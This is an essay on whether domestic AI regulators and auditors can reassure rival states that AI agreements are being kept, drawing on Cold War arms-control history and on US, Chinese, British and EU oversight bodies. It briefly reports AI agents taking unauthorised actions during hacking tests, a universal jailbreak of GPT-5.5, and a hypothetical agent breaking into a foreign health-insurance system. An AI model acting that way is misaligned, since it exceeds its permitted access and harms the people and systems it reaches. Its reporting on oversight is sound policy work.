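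These claims undermine some uses of a regulator more than others. A regulator reports on conduct, such as whether a developer declared its training runs last year, and evidence can settle that. But a rival will also want to know the state's intentions, including whether it plans to abandon the agreement once it is ahead, and even perfect inspections of data centres would reveal little about that.

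Rosato's standard is confidence about another great power's intentions, but a state may learn enough to stay in an agreement without ever becoming that confident. Historical cases of persistent mistrust are therefore evidence against the idea that openness brings full trust, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it brings some. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, and the question remains in dispute.

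Archives offer more direct evidence of what persuades governments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services used to judge an adversary's political intentions. It draws on some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's as the Cold War ended.

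She compared three explanations. Observers might infer an adversary's intentions from its military capabilities, or from actions a hostile state would be reluctant to take, such as withdrawing troops or signing a binding treaty. The third explanation, which she calls selective attention, is that different observers notice different things depending on their own expectations and their organisations' habits. The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two.

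Leaders gave particular weight to vivid information, above all to their personal impressions of the other side's leader. According to Yarhi-Milo, they sometimes ignored signals that the adversary had sacrificed a good deal to send, while paying attention to signals that took less sacrifice but engaged their feelings. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Vivid impressions can be wrong, as when Neville Chamberlain came away from his first meeting with Adolf Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word.

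If AI is similar, a regulator's report is unlikely to reach a rival's leader on its merits, because it is long, technical and written by a stranger. A president who has met his counterpart may trust his own impression more than the report, whether that impression is good or bad. He is much more likely to notice a public quarrel in which the regulator accuses a famous company and a minister attacks the regulator on television. Adverse reports therefore have another advantage over clean ones, besides the statistical one.

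Intelligence analysts are a better audience. They could use published figures on chips and training runs to estimate an adversary's capabilities, but would have less use for an account of the regulator's legal independence. A regulator that wanted foreign analysts to read its reports might therefore do more by publishing detailed totals than by explaining its statute. This is an inference from what the officials in Yarhi-Milo's cases read, since none of those cases involved a domestic regulator.

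### The Senate and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

A dispute in Washington between 1985 and 1988 is more relevant, because a domestic institution publicly resisted its own government over compliance with an agreement while the rival state watched. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It prohibited developing and testing space-based defences, which President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, was meant to explore.

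On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted the testing and development of space-based defences that relied on new physical principles, such as lasers. This became known as the broad interpretation. Days later, the secretary of state said the administration thought this interpretation was justified but would keep its missile defence programme within the older, narrow interpretation for now. Several of the treaty's American negotiators objected that it had never meant what McFarlane claimed.

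The strongest resistance came from the Senate. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired its Armed Services Committee, studied the classified negotiating record and told the Senate over three days in March 1987 that the broad interpretation was wrong. He and Senator Carl Levin backed a provision to deny money for tests beyond the narrow interpretation unless Congress agreed to them. Republicans held up the defence bill for months, but the Senate kept the provision in September. A compromise that autumn limited the next year's tests to those the narrow interpretation allowed. In May 1988, when the Senate approved a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition that presidents must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time.

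The senators' check met every condition of the favourable view. They had access to secret documents, their own source of authority and control over money. They used these publicly against a popular president to defend an interpretation that the Soviet Union shared.

How Soviet leaders interpreted this is harder to establish than what they said about the treaty. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, rejected the broad interpretation in *Pravda* within two weeks of McFarlane's broadcast. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev demanded that both sides confine research on space-based defences to laboratories for ten years, and the summit broke down over this demand. On 28 February 1987, he stopped making a treaty on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to the American programme.

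The order of events makes it doubtful that Congress caused that change. Gorbachev acted before Nunn's speeches and before the main votes, although he could have known by then that many in Congress opposed the broad interpretation. He also had other reasons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently released from internal exile, was arguing in Moscow that a defence in space would not work and that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply.

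There is better evidence that Soviet officials regarded Congress as a separate audience. In September 1987 they let three members of the House of Representatives visit an unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which the Reagan administration had long called a violation of the same treaty. The visitors came away doubting that the Soviet Union had built the radar to guide missile defences. Soviet officials presumably opened the secret site to American legislators because they thought Congress could influence the president. Believing that a domestic body has power is only a first step towards believing its findings.

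At the Washington summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", a phrase each could interpret in its own way. Gorbachev's negotiators still kept asking for a formal American commitment to the treaty, and until September 1989 they refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons without it. So although the summit wording could suggest that Gorbachev was content to let Congress enforce the narrow interpretation, the Senate's resistance did not replace a promise from the American government. It may have made the delay easier to accept.

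The comparison with AI has limits. The Senate is a legislature and has far more power than any regulator. The administration had also announced its policy on television, so Moscow did not need senators to reveal a hidden breach. Their resistance may have reassured Moscow about what the United States would do next, but it could not do so permanently. President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the treaty in 2002, under a clause that allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and Congress did not stop him.

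By contrast, no Soviet institution publicly contradicted the government's claim that the radar, which American satellites had found in 1983, was a station for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his country's new legislature that the radar broke the treaty, as the Americans had been saying for six years. His admission was valuable less for its content than as evidence that the Soviet government had started to behave differently.

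### Open renunciation of biological weapons

The Soviet Union disbelieved a largely true American promise about biological weapons. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The army then destroyed its stocks, and the two superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme in secret, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

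*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes Soviet officials who did not believe that the Americans had stopped their biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, similarly writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a trick and supposed that the Americans had just hidden their programme more carefully.

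Such testimony calls for some caution. People who spent their careers making illegal weapons have a reason to say they thought the other side was making them too. Their superiors, whatever they believed, had a reason to tell them so, because it made the work seem necessary. Many scientists probably sincerely disbelieved Nixon, but it is less certain what the Soviet leadership thought.

American intelligence may also have helped to create the disbelief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat and historian of the Cold War, writes in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the Federal Bureau of Investigation used a double agent to pass Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. If Soviet leaders received these reports, they had to weigh the president's public word against what looked like stolen secrets, and an intelligence service will tend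 to believe the secrets. A domestic regulator's public findings face the same disadvantage. A government that spreads false stories about its own capabilities, perhaps to frighten or mislead a rival, can lead the rival to disbelieve its regulator's findings, even if it never interferes with the regulator.

No independent body was in place to confirm that every agency had obeyed Nixon's renunciation. A Senate committee led by Frank Church partly filled this gap in 1975, when it revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. By the reasoning of the previous section, Moscow should have learned both that an American agency had broken the rules and that an American institution was willing to embarrass it in public, even over a small quantity. But a reader in Moscow who already suspected a large secret programme could easily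 have noticed only the violation.

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured several former American weapons sites. He writes that the trip convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it did. If he is right, outside inspection, which sceptics often prefer to domestic regulators, can persuade an inspector and still fail to convince a government that does not want to be convinced.

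Russia's complaints in 2022 are an example of accusations from a state that may have had no interest in being reassured. After invading Ukraine in February, Russia alleged that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The US Department of Defense had supported Ukrainian laboratories under a public 2005 agreement, as part of a programme to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. In June 2022 the department published a summary stating that it had helped 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites over two decades.

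Publication did not end the dispute, and Russia used public American documents in its case, including a patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva in August and September to consider the complaint but could not agree on a conclusion. Russia then took it to the United Nations Security Council, where on 2 November its proposal for an investigation received two votes, its own and China's. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

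This does not show whether Russian officials believed the allegation. It was clearly useful to them in wartime, and they would probably have responded to the same disclosures in the same way whoever had signed them. The other votes are a little more informative. Only China joined Russia in supporting an investigation, but ten governments were unwilling to reject the proposal outright. Openness seems to have limited the damage the allegation did among other governments. An AI regulator might do the same for a state that a rival falsely accuses, even if it does not persuade the rival.

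These episodes also suggest how publication can backfire. If a regulator reports every small incident, a hostile government can use accurate reports to construct a false story, but withholding them would deny honest analysts the details they need to check the regulator's work. Careful publication can make the reports harder to misuse, for instance by giving totals alongside individual cases so that readers can see how rare the serious ones are, but a determined accuser can leave the totals out.

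### What Chinese analysts notice about American AI

Recent Chinese commentary suggests how analysts in a rival state read evidence about AI companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites a report published on 4 August 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled tests of their hacking abilities. The agents ran on models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Dong also notes that leading American AI companies have warned of the risks and pressed for tighter rules.

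The British institute is part of the government of a close American ally, although it is not a domestic regulator of those companies. Dong, a Chinese analyst, was willing to use its finding. This is consistent with adverse reports carrying more weight than favourable ones, but it is weak evidence of trust because the finding supported an argument Dong wanted to make. It would be much stronger evidence if a Chinese analyst cited a favourable report by the same institute as a reason for reassurance.

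Dong demands proof but does not say who should provide it. A company could publish its own test results, but the complaint about promises would apply to those too. A regulator could confirm that the company had run the tests and had not left out the bad results. That would meet part of the demand without giving a foreign government access to the models. Some details would still have to stay secret, because a full account of how an agent got past its restrictions could help others repeat the attack.

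Chinese analysts also pay attention to the purpose of American institutions. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) describes a shift in Washington from governing innovation towards strategic competition, with talk of "winning the AI race" dominating many policy discussions. An observer who holds this view will ask whether an American regulator exists to restrain American developers or to help them win. The regulator's name and mandate can strengthen the suspicion that it exists to help them. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* lists the 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the signs that Washington had moved from governance to deregulation.

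Americans make similar judgements about Chinese bodies. According to a commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, some in US policy circles saw the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. The commentary also describes growing mistrust between the two governments, which increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue. Observers in either country could likewise see a new regulator in the other as a competitive move.

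Another Tsinghua CISS commentary describes strong incentives to explore cooperation, but lists verification problems and a lack of strategic trust among the main obstacles. It says mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult to achieve in the near term. If governments come to treat advanced AI as one of those capabilities, they will probably restrict what their regulators can publish about it at the time when rivals most want that information.

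Some specialists in the United States and China already study the other country's AI rules in detail. In March 2026, according to China Focus, researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate the most advanced AI. Such specialists could explain to their own governments what a foreign regulator's report means and where its gaps are, and could notice when the regulator's practices change. War on the Rocks suggests that confidence-building measures can provide early warning because they create shared expectations, which make departures stand out. For example, if a regulator had published figures on training runs every quarter for five years and then stopped, a rival would have reason to worry even if it had never quite believed the figures.

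## How independent today's AI regulators are

Specialists can't tell that a foreign regulator has changed unless they know what it was free to do before. No regulator yet checks whether a state is keeping promises about AI that it made to a rival. The nearest equivalents are the bodies that test, register or investigate AI developers, and most of them answer to the government whose promises a rival would want to check.

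### Six tests

To assess a regulator's formal independence, a foreign analyst can look up who appoints its head, who can dismiss her, and who sets its budget. The power to dismiss probably matters most. A government usually appoints the head before it has any plan to cheat, but it can dismiss her later, when her honesty would hurt the government.

A regulator's independence also depends on whether its inspectors can enter a site when the developer or the government objects, and whether it can publish without permission. If a minister must approve every report, he can release only those that find no violations. A law that fixes publication dates helps, because rival states can then treat a missing report as a warning.

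The sixth test is the regulator's record of adverse findings, which is the best evidence of actual independence. The record is weaker evidence if the regulator has found fault only with foreign companies, or with domestic ones that its government already dislikes, because those findings did not require it to defy anyone who could punish it.

### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Until recently, Congress protected many American regulators by setting them up as commissions with several members, who served fixed terms and could be dismissed by the president only for cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had worked this way since 1914. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities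 but did not accuse them of misconduct, and Slaughter sued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Six of the nine justices held that the rule protecting FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause violated the constitutional separation of powers. Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same rule after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner.

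Roberts began from the Constitution, which gives executive power to a single president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to do this, and can answer for their conduct only if he can remove them. Roberts traced this view to a debate in the first Congress in 1789 and to *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

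The 1935 Court had avoided that conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts rejected both categories. In his view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and the FTC did so by making binding rules, judging alleged violations in its own proceedings, and suing companies in federal court.

A regulator that could license AI developers, fine them or stop a training run would have similar powers. Congress could still give its head a fixed term, but the president could remove that person at any time.

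Roberts also disputed that protection from the president makes an agency neutral, arguing that it often makes the agency more subservient to Congress. A rival state should take this argument seriously even if it regrets the ruling, because members of Congress may want American AI to stay ahead as much as any president does.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will, but that the position of lower-ranking officers and civil servants is unsettled. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with two colleagues, predicted chaos as courts work through such questions. The agencies she thought were exposed include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme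 Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

The same day, the Supreme Court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a majority of five justices left in place a lower court's order that kept her in office. They held that the president had not given her the notice and chance to respond that the law required, and that the rule protecting governors was constitutional. The lower courts still had to decide whether the allegations could justify her removal.

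The Court's majority relied on history, placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the early United States' two national banks, whose directors were largely beyond the president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may need a similarly old precedent to win the same protection, but an AI regulator would have trouble finding one.

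Still, the reasoning in *Cook* supports much of the favourable view of domestic regulators. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's 1790 argument that a bank needed private directors because suspicion of political manipulation would "continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank". He treated both actual and apparent independence as essential to the Federal Reserve's design. He also explained that a threat of dismissal can work without being carried out, because a governor who knew she could lose her job over any alleged misstep would have that in mind when deciding what to say and how to vote.

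The same would be true of an AI regulator without protection from dismissal. A president could fire her quickly, but he could hardly hide it, and a rival state would take a sudden firing as a warning. If she softened a report to keep her job, the rival would get no such warning.

Congress can still make interference more awkward. The Congressional Research Service mentions procedural rules, quorums, and supermajority votes. For example, Congress might require a commission member from the opposition party to approve every clean report on AI compliance. A president could respond by leaving the opposition's seats empty, but then the commission could not issue clean reports, and the rival state would notice their absence.

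### Oversight inside the administration

The federal bodies that deal with AI have few of these safeguards. The FTC is the strongest of them in law, but the National Law Review noted after the ruling that it was down to two commissioners, both from the president's party, though it was designed for five from both parties. It has still continued to act against large companies. In September 2025, six months after the dismissals, it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in a case that the previous administration had begun. That is evidence of independence from industry, but little evidence of whether the commission would publish a finding that embarrassed the White House.

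Trump has preferred to work through agreements with developers. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House calls an accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the commitment has no legal force and names no auditors.

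After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones, none of which commits a company to publish what its auditor finds. A rival state would therefore hear of a clean result from the company that paid for the audit.

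A presidential task force called the Super Intelligence Force handles most of the oversight of the accord. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He is a very poor choice for reassuring rival states, because officials in Beijing would receive assurances about American AI from the man who oversees American spying on China. The choice may still make sense domestically, since intelligence agencies understand hacking and can protect secrets.

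The task force is also unsure how hard to press the companies. In November it warned developers that they had to report security incidents or face unspecified consequences. An unnamed official told Bloomberg, in an account carried by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, that officials at the December meeting instead urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. This leniency may well produce more reports, but they would go to the government, and there would be fewer public penalties from which a foreign analyst might learn of a breach. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is a member of the task force.

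The Justice Department now coordinates its work on AI more closely. In October it set up a task force that may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges in AI matters. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum's statement that American leadership in AI must "be safeguarded against compromise". Coordination can keep agencies from interfering with each other's work, but it also gives political appointees early knowledge of any case that might harm a leading developer.

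The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is responsible for technical testing. It has staff who can examine advanced models, but no statute protects its director from dismissal, and companies submit their models voluntarily. A June 2026 executive order on reviewing advanced models before release kept participation voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, which suggests that they did not expect it to constrain them severely.

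### A standards body run by the industry

If the president can dismiss any federal regulator, one solution is to move oversight outside the government. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Under his proposal, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan.

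Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the fullest case for private oversight in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). He starts from Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After *Slaughter*, he argues, an AI agency could offer little more than that, because its head would work for the president. He applies the same criticism to the Treasury's version of the FINRA plan, since the new body would report to a Treasury official.

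Gadinis's alternative starts from what companies already do. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that name the capabilities that would stop a release, and describe each model's weaknesses at launch. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But Gadinis says the companies have no one independent to confirm that they followed their own procedures. He would add a written standard, drawn up by people with no stake in the companies, and a profession of auditors to check each developer against it.

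Accounting is the model. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years it was what Gadinis calls a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to firms and began drawing salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

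This history is encouraging because it shows that states that distrust each other can still use the same definitions, a point Gadinis does not pursue. If the United States and China agreed on how to count the computation in a training run, their analysts could at least compare figures counted the same way, and neither state would have to accept the other's regulator. But someone would still have to find out whether a developer had left a run out, because a standard settles only how to count.

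The main objection to Gadinis is that whoever pays the auditors may capture them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluation in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board. But public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest, they note, and a board can drift away from the public's priorities.

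What auditors report can depend on how they are paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with auditors whom factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit.

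So industry money doesn't have to ruin an audit if the industry can't choose the auditor. This is a good argument against the present accord, which lets each company hire its own auditor. People in the auditing business agree that something is missing, though they have services to sell. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm offers AI audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

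Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers pay only for shared testing equipment, so that their money doesn't fund judgements about safety. Neutral funders would pay the people who define what "safe" means, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. Outside testers now see only what a company chooses to show them, usually under a confidentiality agreement, so the proposal would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements. A developer that wanted to shut the testers out would then have to break a contract in public.

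Two difficulties would remain even with better funding, and the first is legal. American courts allow private bodies to exercise government power only under official supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI body with the power to compel developers would therefore need a supervisor, and after *Slaughter* the president could dismiss that supervisor. Without one, the body would have to rely on developers' consent.

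The other is secrecy. AI testers may come across information that would help an enemy build a weapon, which FINRA's examiners do not. Nguyen and colleagues expect such a body to become a prime target for foreign spies, and they want it to decide in advance what it will publish, what it will tell only the developer and what it will classify. Otherwise, they worry, the classified part will keep growing. A rival would then see that the government could decide what the board published, even without a seat on it. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest reserving seats for allied governments, which might otherwise hesitate to accept an American industry body's judgements, but a rival would have more reason to hesitate than an ally.

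### An auditor for Congress

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that Congress may still establish independent agencies to help it with its own functions. He cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. Congress already has one such agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes.

The comptroller general, who heads the GAO, does well on most of the tests. The president appoints him for a single 15-year term from a list that congressional leaders help prepare, and cannot dismiss him. The GAO publishes most of its reports and has a record of findings against the government of the day. In May 2025, it found that the Transportation Department had illegally withheld money Congress had provided for electric-vehicle chargers.

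The limit comes from *Bowsher v. Synar*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. Congress had passed a law that required automatic budget cuts if the deficit grew too large. The comptroller general decided how large the cuts should be, and the president had to carry them out. The Court held that the comptroller general could not exercise executive power because Congress could remove him. Otherwise, Congress would control the execution of its own laws.

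Together, *Bowsher* and *Slaughter* leave little room for a regulator that enforces the law independently of the president. If the regulator executes the law, the president must be able to dismiss its head. If Congress keeps the power of dismissal, the regulator may only investigate and report, so it could not fine a developer or stop a training run.

An AI auditor modelled on the US Government Accountability Office could count chips, compare declarations with electricity bills and publish the results. Its inability to impose fines would be a serious weakness for a domestic audience, but it would matter much less to a rival state, which wants to know whether anyone broke the rules and would gain little from an American fine. If the auditor found a breach, the rival could decide for itself how to respond.

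The main doubt is whether the GAO could get access to AI developers. It has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but no general right to enter private companies. Congress would have to grant that right, and a developer could argue that the GAO would be executing a mandate against a private party if it forced its way into a data centre. Congress could reply that it has long used subpoenas to gather information for legislation, but the Supreme Court has not said how far an auditor could go on that basis. Congress could also make access a condition of federal contracts, which several leading developers hold.

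The auditor would be independent only of the president. Congress would control its budget and could dismiss its head, and *Slaughter* warns about agencies that yield to Congress. When different parties hold Congress and the White House, the auditor would have powerful protectors and strong reasons to look for violations. A rival should give its clean reports more weight in those years, much as foreign governments in Schultz's account learn more from a threat when an opposition party backs it.

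### Judges and state governments

Federal judges are the most secure officials in the American system, since they serve for life and only impeachment can remove them. They cannot send inspectors to a data centre on their own initiative, but in a lawsuit they can order a company to accept a monitor. After Apple lost a case about e-book prices in 2013, a judge appointed an outside monitor to review its compliance with competition law, despite the company's strong objections. The president cannot dismiss such a monitor, who answers to the court.

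But someone has to bring the case, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to sue a developer for a training run that the White House had approved. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends the lawsuit. Courts are therefore more useful for supporting other checks. A judge can order an agency to publish a report that the law requires, and *Cook* confirmed that judges can sometimes keep a dismissed official in her post while she contests the dismissal.

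State governments have more freedom to start an investigation. The president cannot dismiss the attorney general of California, whom the state's voters elect. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Gadinis reports that California also registered AI auditors in September, but he asks what standards they are supposed to apply.

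New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports. The governor chooses the head of that department, so the office will be independent of the federal government but not of the governor. For a rival that has an agreement with the federal government, this is a reasonable place to put a regulator, because the officials who sign the reports would have no part in the agreement and might belong to a different party from the president.

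The state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk and largely let the developer decide how to assess it. They do not require anything like a declaration of every large training run. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but a state has no authority over federal laboratories and cannot inspect classified work. States also cannot make treaties, so a governor who tried to promise China regular access to state findings would face a constitutional objection.

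The federal government is also trying to limit state AI laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a group of lawyers to challenge them in court, and its newer task force has absorbed that work. Congress could override the laws altogether. If it did so while an agreement was in force, a rival country would lose a source of evidence, but the rival would see this happen.

### China, Britain and the European Union

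China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is both a government agency and the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It shares the work with several ministries, including those responsible for industry, science and public security. The table compares the Cyberspace Administration with three testing and regulatory bodies elsewhere.

| Body | Who controls the head's job | Access to developers | Example of a finding or penalty |
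|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce secretary | Voluntary | Security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Party leadership | Compulsory for services offered to the public | Fine of about $1.2 billion for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, 2022 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The ministry that houses it | Voluntary | A method of defeating the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 2026 |
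| EU AI Office | European Commission | Compulsory for general-purpose models on the EU market | Could not impose fines before August 2026 |

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the only regulator in the table that has imposed a large penalty on one of its own country's leading companies. It began investigating Didi two days after the company listed its shares in New York, and later fined it for breaking laws on data and network security. The regulator is clearly not subservient to industry, but Didi had displeased the authorities by listing abroad. The fine is therefore evidence that the regulator will punish a company that displeases the government. It gives an American analyst no evidence about whether the regulator would expose a training run that the Party leadership had ordered.

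China's rules also leave out some of the training runs that the promise would cover. Its 2023 measures on generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration issued with six other bodies, apply to services for the public in China and exclude research and development that does not reach the public. Foreign analysts can see who is releasing what from the regulator's published lists of hundreds of registered services, but a developer could train a very large model for internal use without appearing on them.

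American and Chinese regulators differ less in their protection from dismissal than they did before *Slaughter*, but the institutions around them still set them apart. On the day the Supreme Court gave the president control over the FTC, it refused to let him remove a central banker. Congress can hold hearings on a regulator that has become inactive, and a state attorney general can bring a case that a federal agency has dropped. No Chinese court or legislature has a comparable record of publicly defying the leadership. Chinese ministries compete, and an official in one might want to expose a breach by another, but foreigners would rarely hear about the dispute.

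Britain's AI Security Institute has a good record despite having almost no formal independence. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it powers or protects its staff. OpenAI still gave it access to GPT-5.5 before release. The institute found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and published the result. Its reputation comes from the skill of its staff and from publications like this one.

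However, the institute mostly tests models from American companies, so its adverse findings do the British government little harm. Similarly, the Commerce Department centre's report on DeepSeek suited an administration that wanted buyers to choose American models. Neither body has yet had to report that its own government broke a promise.

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the four. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine the companies that make them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The AI Act also has a rule close to the promise about training runs, which requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model for the EU market reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The Act does not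 apply to systems solely for military or national security use.

The EU's AI Office is not independent of the European Commission, which appoints its head and funds it. But EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any national government. If France promised a rival to declare its large training runs, the AI Office could check the French developer Mistral without answering to the French president. The rival would see this as closer to a limited form of outside inspection than to domestic regulation. The Office would lose this independence if the EU as a whole made the promise.

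The Commission's record is similar to Britain's. In April 2025 it fined two American companies, Apple and Meta, €500 million and €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. A first large fine against a European AI developer should impress a Chinese or American analyst more.

### Who tells the other government, and when

A cross-border AI incident would test these bodies before any treaty does. Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into the computers of another country's public health-insurance scheme. The developer may be the first to find out, from its own logs. The foreign government will want to know what happened and will remember who told it.

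Under American law, the developer can report to several authorities, all of them American. In California it must inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose officials may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. The law exempts the report from public-records requests, and the office's first public summary, due in 2027, will leave out companies' names. A developer could therefore meet every deadline without the foreign government hearing anything.

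The federal task force would be free to decide whether and when to pass on a warning. EU law, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents directly to the AI Office without undue delay, wherever they are headquartered. The EU therefore has a legal right, which China and Australia lack, to such reports from American developers.

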